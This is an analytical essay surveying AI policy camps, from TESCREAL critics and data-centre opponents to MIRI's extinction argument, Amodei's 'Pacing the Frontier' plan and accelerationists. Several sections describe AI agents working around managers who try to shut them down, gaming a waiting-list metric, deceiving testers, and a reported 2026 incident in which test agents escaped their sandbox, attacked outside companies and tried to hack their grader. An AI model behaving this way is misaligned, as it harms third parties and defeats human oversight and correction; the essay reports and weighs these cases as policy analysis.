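Some activists also ask why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people at most tasks. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form "TESCREAL": transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' members variously hope to transcend human biology, expect machines to surpass human intelligence, want to settle space, try to reason and give more effectively, or give great moral weight to people in the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the drive for AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the attitudes of that tradition survive in the AGI movement and lead to systems that harm marginalised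 groups and centralise power.

The argument starts from the premise that the seven movements form one bundle. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, offers the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and has close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists. Ozy Brennan criticizes the concept in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* but accepts that the label reveals something. Brennan notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Marc Andreessen, who wants it sped up, both expect intelligences descended from humanity to spread across the stars. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would likewise point out how much Republicans and Democrats share. But many effective altruists worry about AI without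 accepting transhumanism, and overlapping membership does not show that each member holds every belief. Even Globaïa's sympathetic guide to the paper includes that caution.

The next premise is the link to eugenics. Torres distinguishes a first wave of eugenicists, who tried to control who had children, from a second, who looked to genetic engineering and other technologies. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism". *Against TESCREALISM* calls this argument a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin, since by the same reasoning a eugenicist's great-great-grandson would be a eugenicist too. The objection works against an argument from ancestry alone, but it is weaker against Torres's further claim that transhumanists still share the aim of improving the human stock. Even so, parents who choose a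 treatment are doing something very different from a state that sterilises people.

Torres and Gebru also hold that racism and contempt for disabled people persist in these communities. Torres found that some leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. These examples are damaging to the people concerned, but Torres was looking for them, and nobody can tell how typical they are without a comparison with other academic or professional circles.

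For policy, the most important premise is that these beliefs drive the race to AGI. Gebru points to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic received from people connected with effective altruism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on her work to argue that fear of an apocalypse has spurred believers to try to develop the technology first. This fits some of the founders, several of whom signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building. It does not explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Google spend so much on the same goal. The simpler explanation in *Artificial Power* is that larger models favour the firms that already own the data and the computers. If Brennan and colleagues are right, the companies would probably behave much the same without these beliefs.

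Gebru and Torres also make a case against AGI that does not depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a system only against a stated purpose, and AGI has none. A program that transcribes Tigrinya in a clinic has a known language, setting and acceptable rate of error. For a system that is supposed to do anything, testers cannot list the conditions in which it must work. Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* stresses that the companies building AGI do not agree on what it is, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term has brought confusion and controversy instead of shared goals. Developers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. General models can therefore be tested, but only incompletely, which is still a good argument for the narrow, well-defined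 systems that Gebru and Torres prefer.

Torres's wider programme is harder to defend. Ozy Brennan quotes a call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. Few activists call for this, and AI Now's programme does not require it.

### Strikes and contract clauses

Brennan and colleagues call worker organising the clearest path to protection from AI. Unlike most other critics, workers can stop production. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract they won, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they give them. Studios also cannot treat AI output as the source material for a script, which would have reduced the writer's pay and credit. Video-game performers struck for nearly eleven months from July 2024 and won rules on consent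 for digital copies of their voices and bodies.

The writers' contract lets a writer choose to use AI with the company's permission, so the strike changed who decides, which is close to what activists say they want. But the contract covers only the employers who signed it, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The applicants for the nursing assistant jobs have nobody to strike on their behalf. AI Now hopes that unions will use their power beyond their own workplaces, against the technology sector as a whole, but the contracts won so far are between particular unions and employers.

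### Data centres

Companies need land, water, electricity and often a zoning decision to build a data centre, so county boards and city councils that have no authority over AI models have some authority over the buildings that run them. Brennan and Finn (2025) wrote *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, a manual for using that authority, which AI Now published in draft in December 2025 and expanded online the following spring. They recommend moratoriums or, where a moratorium cannot pass, weaker protections such as limits on tax breaks, rules against passing costs to other electricity customers, and labour standards.

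The counts of blocked projects vary with the place and the method:

| Who counted | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Indiana, to December 2025 | At least 13 data centres rejected or withdrawn |
| Data Center Watch | United States, May 2024 to March 2025 | $18 billion of projects blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| Data Center Watch | United States, late March to June 2025 | $98 billion blocked or delayed |

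Figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, suggest that opposition grew quickly in 2025, but they do not show that the country will have that much less computing power. Nearly three quarters of the first total consists of delays, and the dollar amounts are what developers announced, which may exceed what they would have spent. A developer turned away by one county can also apply in the next. AI Now attributes the Indiana rejections and withdrawals to grassroots opposition, though companies may also have had other reasons to withdraw.

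The city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected Project Blue, a data-centre plan linked to Amazon Web Services, and public anger led to a draft ordinance on large water users. The developer carried on without the council's approval. The AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* cites this as a reason for broader rules, and warns that local restrictions can push a project into neighbouring areas. New York had a moratorium by October 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of it at the People's AI Assembly, which the AI Now Institute organised with the media group More Perfect Union.

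Many opponents got involved for reasons that have little to do with AI. An interviewee in an article that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage describes people who join because a proposal appears in their community "all of a sudden, overnight". Data Center Watch found that 55% of the elected officials who publicly opposed large projects were Republicans, few of whom are likely to share AI Now's view of capitalism. The groups that advised on the toolkit also have different aims. MediaJustice and the Athena Coalition campaign against the power of technology companies, while the Piedmont Environmental Council protects land in Virginia and the Alliance for Affordable Energy works on electricity in Louisiana. Memphis Community Against Pollution combines both kinds of complaint, opposing the fumes from Musk's xAI supercomputer as the latest burden on historically Black neighbourhoods.

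These opponents differ in whether better terms would satisfy them. If a developer promised to pay for its own power supply, cool its machines with recycled water and build on a disused factory site, many people who fear higher bills or dry wells would drop their objection. AI Now would still object, because the data centre would serve the companies it wants to weaken. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, uses the activists' language about "Silicon Valley's tech tycoons", but its demands for clean, cheap energy and community protections would allow construction to go ahead if they were met.

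Activists are trying to turn the local fights into a shared cause. Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, adapted the toolkit for its members, with the stated aim of making decisions about technology, land, energy and water benefit working people instead of corporations. Red Wine & Blue (2026), which organises suburban women, taught the toolkit's proposals in a workshop. But groups can use the toolkit without accepting its theory, and a coalition built on electricity bills could shrink once companies agree to pay them. So far, combining local grievances with the wider cause has helped, and data centres became an issue in the November 2026 elections.

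### Fatalism and the missing national programme

Critics such as Oldenburg and Papyshev, who compared the camps' visions of the future, accuse activists of fatalism. Activists reply that the companies are the fatalists. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of two essays that promote AGI, argues that such writing presents the choices of particular firms and investors as the natural course of history, so that anyone who objects seems to be resisting progress. The reply is partly fair. Brennan and colleagues insist that the industry's success "is not inevitable", and they describe uses of AI they would welcome, such as tools that protect workers from injury. But they weaken their case when they write that AI always degrades the lives of the marginalised, because a reader who believed that would see no point in designing better systems.

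The criticism that activists have no national programme is partly out of date. AI Now's toolkit has a federal section, and the organisation has repeatedly argued its case in Washington. According to the AI Now Institute, Kak testified in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a "People's AI Action Plan" followed in July in response to the Trump administration's plan. Myers West appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Brennan and colleagues also propose a "zero trust" agenda, under which the law would ban the most harmful uses and companies would no longer evaluate themselves.

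These demands leave large questions open, such as which uses to forbid first and what Congress should do if companies build their data centres abroad. The most ambitious demand, breaking up the largest firms, depends heavily on the courts. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues counted the federal antitrust cases against Google and Meta as major legal wins. That September a judge declined to make Google sell Chrome but ordered it to share some search data with competitors, and in November another judge ruled for Meta.

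## X-risk advocates and the prevention of an AI catastrophe

X-risk advocates expect a sufficiently capable AI system to escape human control whether a monopoly, a start-up or an elected government builds it. Breaking up the largest technology firms would therefore do little about the danger that worries them. They want to prevent anyone from building such a system before researchers know how to make it safe. The coalition includes both protesters outside Anthropic's office and Anthropic's chief executive, and its members disagree sharply over whether to stop the work or slow it down. X-risk advocates have good evidence that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue, but their argument that this could cause human extinction depends much more on judgement.

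### MIRI's argument

The most complete statement of the case is MIRI's *The Problem*, one of the three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared. It first argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. Programs for chess and Go kept improving after they overtook people. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and no records of human games, and three days later it was stronger than any human player. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and companies can add computing power by connecting more chips. Once AI systems do much of the research on AI, each generation could also shorten the wait for the next. MIRI's researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

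They then argue that any system able to finish long and difficult tasks will behave as though it had a goal, even if it has no feelings or desires. Stockfish, the top chess program, has neither, yet it changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it and never stops playing to win. Customers will pay for AI that gets past obstacles in the same way. Suppose a hospital group tells an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. If the group ran out of operating theatres, a capable agent would look for spare ones elsewhere. But a manager who wanted to switch the agent off, or give it a different task, would also be an obstacle, and a powerful enough system would work around the manager too.

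This matters more because developers cannot choose the goal precisely. Nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and they cannot tell from those numbers what goal the model has learned. MIRI separates the problem of picking a goal that would be safe to pursue without limit ("outer alignment") from the problem of getting any particular goal into the system at all ("inner alignment"), which it considers more basic. Its researchers compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, the hospital's agent might learn to delete patients from the list, since that also makes it shorter.

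Hospital staff would notice the deletions and correct the agent, which is how developers improve all their systems today. MIRI expects this method to fail with a system that can overpower its makers, because they could not correct it after its first serious mistake. Testing would not settle the question either, because good behaviour from a system that has no chance of seizing control is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one. MIRI compares such a test to watching how a candidate for high office plays a board game. An uncontrolled system would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people live on, and a reason to remove people who might build a rival. Some optimists hope that it would find trade with humans worthwhile, but MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived.

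Competition can lead two AI laboratories to race even if both would rather slow down together. If one slows, the other can win the market by racing, and if one races, the other must race to avoid losing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. In MIRI's view, a careful company that stops work achieves little because less careful ones carry on. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

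### Where critics leave the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI because they expect organisations to adopt better models slowly enough to find and fix mistakes. This is persuasive for hospitals and banks, but less so for a system that can act directly over the internet, without physical changes such as redesigning a factory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the danger is serious but disputes MIRI's account of goals. He has criticised the "hidden assumption" that a powerful AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A defender of MIRI's position in the LessWrong discussion *On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that MIRI argues carefully for this conclusion. MIRI does argue for it, with its point about long tasks and obstacles, but that argument shows only that a capable system must be persistent while it works on a task.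 A person can be persistent at work and still hold many goals, some of which restrain the others.

Many of the sympathetic critics accept the earlier steps of the argument but reject the claim that developers will get only one try. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* imagines three years of work with near-human systems before anyone builds an obviously superhuman one, and thinks this would make takeover about a third as likely. MIRI does not expect that much time, because AI would speed up its own development. It also warns that early systems will deceive their testers clumsily, which may lead people to conclude that deception is nothing to worry about. The disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If they do, time and careful testing could greatly reduce the risk, but if they don't, extra testing mainly produces false confidence.

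### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to use the pause it proposed to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading laboratories paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement asked for no particular policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of the laboratories to sign. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, but by then most governments had turned their attention to growth.

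In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into outside companies. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. Amodei (2026) cites it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and describes a swarm of agents that acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. The incident gave X-risk advocates, who had previously relied on analogies and staged experiments, an unplanned case outside the laboratory.

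The July incident supports the middle of MIRI's argument. While working on a task, the agents treated a security barrier as an obstacle and pursued a good score in a way their developers did not intend. By contrast, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment that MIRI cites, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model. The incident does not show that an AI system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and a pragmatist could fairly call the incident a failure of ordinary computer security.

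A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on the early signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and SmarterX, an AI education company, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

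The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this by presenting the letter as a demand to slow down. In its statement of support, OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The statement is reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI more than the companies do. Still, the letter differs from the one in 2023 because many of its signatories do the work that a slowdown would affect. Altman also said that development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. According to Axios, he said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally".

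Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

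His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei admits that some of this is legally difficult. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, the same law that ethics-activists want to use against these companies.
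3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, provided that they can verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China in the meantime.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI thinks the research might take several generations of scientists. Both want a delay, but they disagree by decades about how long it should be.

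According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel does not limit AI development, but the two governments would need something like it before they could agree on a shared limit.

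### What each wing wants governments to do

MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence everywhere until scientists agree that it can be built without destroying humanity. It first asks them to build an "off switch" by identifying everyone doing frontier work, tracking the specialised chips, confining the work to a few monitored sites and deciding in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that governments which reject a ban might still build this system, because it could also help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic. PauseAI, a protest group, campaigns for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. A halt of this kind would bind armies as well as companies, but it would not remove systems already in use, such as résumé filters and police cameras.

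A halt would be difficult because rival governments would have to trust each other's inspections, and MIRI concedes that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. Amodei opposes a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable, and finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible. This complaint is fair, since that belief largely separates the two wings.

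Amodei speaks for a wing of X-risk advocates that wants binding tests. In June 2026, he announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the proposal is patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If a company trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, outside testers would have to check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems, whether it might escape control, and how far it could automate AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

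A rule about releases would have done little to prevent the July incident, in which the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. The November proposals deal with this better. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and that regulators could block those activities too. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would stop models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He gives no figures for those levels, leaving them to a qualified agency such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The scheme's effect depends on where they are set, since high levels would change very little and low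 ones would amount to a pause.

The third wing asks for transparency and outside audits. Encode, a student-founded advocacy group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a frontier-safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Encode then co-sponsored SB 53, which became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Companies do not need the state's approval under SB 53 to train or release a model, so the law is much cheaper to comply with and was easier to pass.

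SB 53 shares a weakness with the impact assessments that Colorado abandoned, in that both rely largely on companies to describe themselves. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the Californian law and kept another as its real policy, and he doubts that an unwilling company would find any required report hard to game. Outside audits should help if the auditors can see enough. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The wings overlap on audits, because Amodei's embedded evaluators are a form of outside audit and MIRI's halt would need inspectors with much the same access.

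### Whether the case rests on speculation

Researchers in AI ethics have complained for years that X-risk advocates lack evidence. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list the criticisms without endorsing them. Critics say that advocates do not explain how AI would kill everyone, put probabilities on catastrophes without any basis and draw poor analogies with nuclear weapons. Some add that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harm AI already does.

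Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are weak. MIRI itself quotes two widely different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, and one from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, that spans most of the range from 0 to 100%. David Krueger, who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, gives his estimate in an interview by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* relies on figures from Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research.

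| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction without an aggressive and early policy response | Above 90% |
| Hinton | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | The existential threat, with no date | Above 50% |
| Leike, August 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | 10% to 90% |
| Krueger | Extinction if governments do not change course | More likely than not |
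| Greenblatt | AI takeover with roughly today's safety effort | About 45% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover with an enforced international agreement and a slowdown | About 7% |

These guesses concern different events under different conditions, and nobody can check them against past cases. Greenblatt calls his figures tentative. The essay that quotes them argues that companies already know most of the basic precautions but don't take them because governments don't require them to. That may well be true even if his numbers are wrong.

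MIRI replies that not knowing the details is no reason to expect a good outcome. Someone who does not know which lottery ticket will win should still expect to lose, and MIRI thinks most goals an AI might end up with would be fatal to people. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because developers do not draw goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward answers that people like, though no one knows how much of this training's effect would last in a far more capable system. But advocates can justify a policy without showing that extinction is likely. Governments regulate nuclear reactors to prevent accidents they consider very unlikely. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be ample reason to require tests and audits, but a worldwide halt needs a stronger argument because it would also delay any benefits AI might bring to medicine.

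### Whether it means rule by experts

Oldenburg and Papyshev say that the thinkers behind this view favour expert-led governance at the expense of wider democratic debate. MIRI's position partly supports this claim. When its researchers consider a crash programme to solve the control problem, they want it run by people "only answerable to" experts who can reject bad ideas, though they doubt that enough such experts exist.

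The movement's habits have been similar, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. For years its members preferred long technical posts and private meetings, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning about superintelligence helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. But when 17 prominent safety experts were asked about the field's mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

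Some advocates defend the inside approach. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints and eventually drop the issue of extinction, and that it would damage the credibility experts now have. MIRI's leaders have instead appealed to the public. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026.

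Going public also has risks. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had posted messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and the group condemned the attack and all violence. One case is weak evidence of what public warnings usually lead to, and according to the Transformer article, decades of climate activism have not produced attacks on oil executives on that scale.

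The charge of expert rule applies much more to Amodei's tests than to a treaty halting AI. Elected governments would have to negotiate and adopt the treaty, probably after a long public argument. Under the tests, a technical agency would set the thresholds that determine whether the world's most powerful models go ahead, and few voters could follow its reasoning. Few voters can follow the reasoning of aviation and medicines regulators either, but legislatures set those agencies' aims and courts can review their actions. A law establishing the AI tests would need both safeguards.

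### Whether it serves the leading laboratories

The people who say AI might end the world are often the ones building it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has said that one would suspect a mistake if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bristow and colleagues note that companies benefit from the story of existential risk, because a product that could destroy humanity sounds worth investing in, and because leading firms can more easily afford to comply with the rules such a danger would call for.

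Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, so it had an obvious interest in a rule that kept every company in its current position. Karpf argues that even a sincere market leader should not decide how fast its competitors may go.

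Most of this criticism does not apply to MIRI, which wants Anthropic's frontier work stopped along with everyone else's and accuses the companies of using their small safety programmes as a "fig leaf" against regulation. The transparency wing also supports laws that many of the companies fought. Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants states to remain free to go beyond federal rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Diario TI reports that his proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which answers part of the worry about start-ups. However, a start-up would come under the rules as soon as it caught up.

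Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work. However, it had released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is thin evidence. Anthropic's own waiting period before it uses a new model to improve the next one is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

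## AI accelerators and the case for faster development with fewer rules

AI accelerators would object to Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days because of what people lose while they wait. They argue that if AI is about to speed up the search for medicines, a delay will kill people who can't be identified, and regulators will overlook those deaths because they count only the harm AI does. They also hold that the law already forbids most of that harm, that heavy rules protect large companies from small ones, and that China will not slow down. They are right that delay causes losses, but their estimates of those losses are poor. The best-known estimate, $600 billion, depends almost entirely on one implausible assumption.

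### What delay costs

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" opens with the sentence "We are being lied to" (Hagy, 2023). He says the lie is that technology takes jobs, widens inequality and ruins the environment. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep it going because rich countries are running short of people and resources are limited. He also thinks the world could easily support 50 billion people, and that the population could grow further once people settle other planets (Jones, 2023).

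He therefore regards deaths that result from holding back AI as a form of murder, because he believes AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics.

Suppose an AI system would help chemists find a drug that saves 20,000 people a year, and a safety rule holds the system back for three months. If nothing else changed, the drug would arrive three months late and 5,000 people would die who could have been saved. This is a serious argument, and drug regulators face the same choice whenever they ask for another trial. But the drug would still need years of clinical trials, and if a shortage of patients or laboratories set the pace, the rule might cause no extra deaths. And if delaying a useful system counts as murder, then so does rushing out a faulty one that kills people.

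### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) give a stranger reason for developing AI faster. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", and the movement's other founders started from a physics theory that matter tends to organise itself into structures that capture and use up energy more effectively. They see life, intelligence and markets as successive examples, and conclude that people should advance this process by building more intelligence and using more energy. Their followers call opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

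Even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature does not give anyone a duty to speed it up. E/acc's founders had no particular attachment to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Andreessen does, since in his manifesto people remain the "apex predator" and technology works for them. An X-risk advocate who fears that machines will replace humanity therefore disagrees with some of e/acc about whether that would be bad, but has to argue with Andreessen about whether it will happen.

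The movement has influenced policy mostly through its enthusiasm for speed. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that shares this enthusiasm, left the physics out of its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). The group compared AI with agriculture, printing and electricity and asked for "permissionless" development, meaning that nobody should need approval before building.

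### Punish harm and leave development alone

Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) give the fullest version of the legal argument in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, which summarises what the firm told the White House that March. They point out that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law punishes people who use one to hurt somebody. They want the same approach to AI, with officials enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and competition, and legislators filling any gaps that appear. In their view, regulating how developers build models would burden companies out of "speculative fear" without directly protecting consumers.

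Accelerators add that such rules hurt small companies most, because some start-ups have no lawyer on staff. If documents, testing and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.0025%. Large companies might even welcome the rule. This is a good argument against applying the same duties to every company, but legislators can exempt small firms, as California did in SB 53.

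Ethics-pragmatists agree with much of this because they also rely on existing law, but they disagree with accelerators when nobody enforces it. Because of President Trump's 2025 order on disproportionate effects, a woman rejected by the hospital group's software cannot expect much help from federal agencies.

The computer analogy also fails for some dangerous products. The law does closely regulate how companies build aircraft and test medicines, because too many people would die if regulators waited for the first disaster. A law that covered only the use of finished products would also not have covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, though existing law on hacking and negligence might help the victims afterwards.

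### The race with China

OpenAI's own submission centred on rivalry with China. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that America's lead is narrow and shrinking. As evidence he cited R1, a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he judged it at best equal to several American models.

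He also argued that China can direct money, energy and engineers as it pleases and can press poorer countries to adopt its systems. American states had introduced 781 AI bills in a little over two months, and they can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever the law says, he wrote, and if American companies cannot, the race is "effectively over". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, made a similar case in *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored Axios interview, saying that China would invest a trillion dollars by 2030.

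Some of this is sound. A country that builds its hospitals and ministries around Chinese models will find it hard to switch, and the Chinese government could give orders to the companies that supply them. But most state bills concern matters such as deepfakes or hiring, which have little effect on how fast a laboratory trains its best model. Lehane does not estimate how many months the remaining bills would delay American laboratories, so it is unclear whether they threaten the American lead or only inconvenience the companies that hold it.

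Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, observes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. He calls the idea that America would immediately lose if companies had to pay for training data "absurd". That seems fair, since the companies were already spending far more on computers than any plausible licence would cost.

People who accept the race with China can also want very different policies. Amodei, for example, pairs a slowdown with keeping advanced chips from China. Chip controls hold China back without relaxing any rules at home. MIRI's researchers would reply that winning the race is no advantage if nobody can control the finished system.

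### The 2025 Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, the orders dealt with data-centre permits, ideological bias in AI the government buys, and exports. The law firm Katten counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan. These actions are recommendations to agencies and do not themselves change the law.

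The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) directs agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider each state's AI rules and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. Under the plan, the federal government would not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but the word is not defined. The plan also directs officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under President Biden and to seek changes to past FTC orders that unduly burden AI. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which Colorado's 2024 law had used as a standard.

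The plan would also exempt many data centres from detailed environmental review, open federal land to them and speed up connections to the electricity grid. It recommends that the government help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies, and tighten controls on chips and chipmaking parts that might reach China. It encourages companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

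The plan is less hostile to safety work than the accelerators' rhetoric suggests. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and calls for federal research on interpretability (explaining why a model produced an answer) and on controlling AI systems. It would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. It even proposes one mandatory rule, under which institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rule would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

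They also blame slow AI adoption partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. This fits badly with the claim that rules are the main obstacle, because a hospital that distrusts a vendor may buy sooner once an outsider has tested the product.

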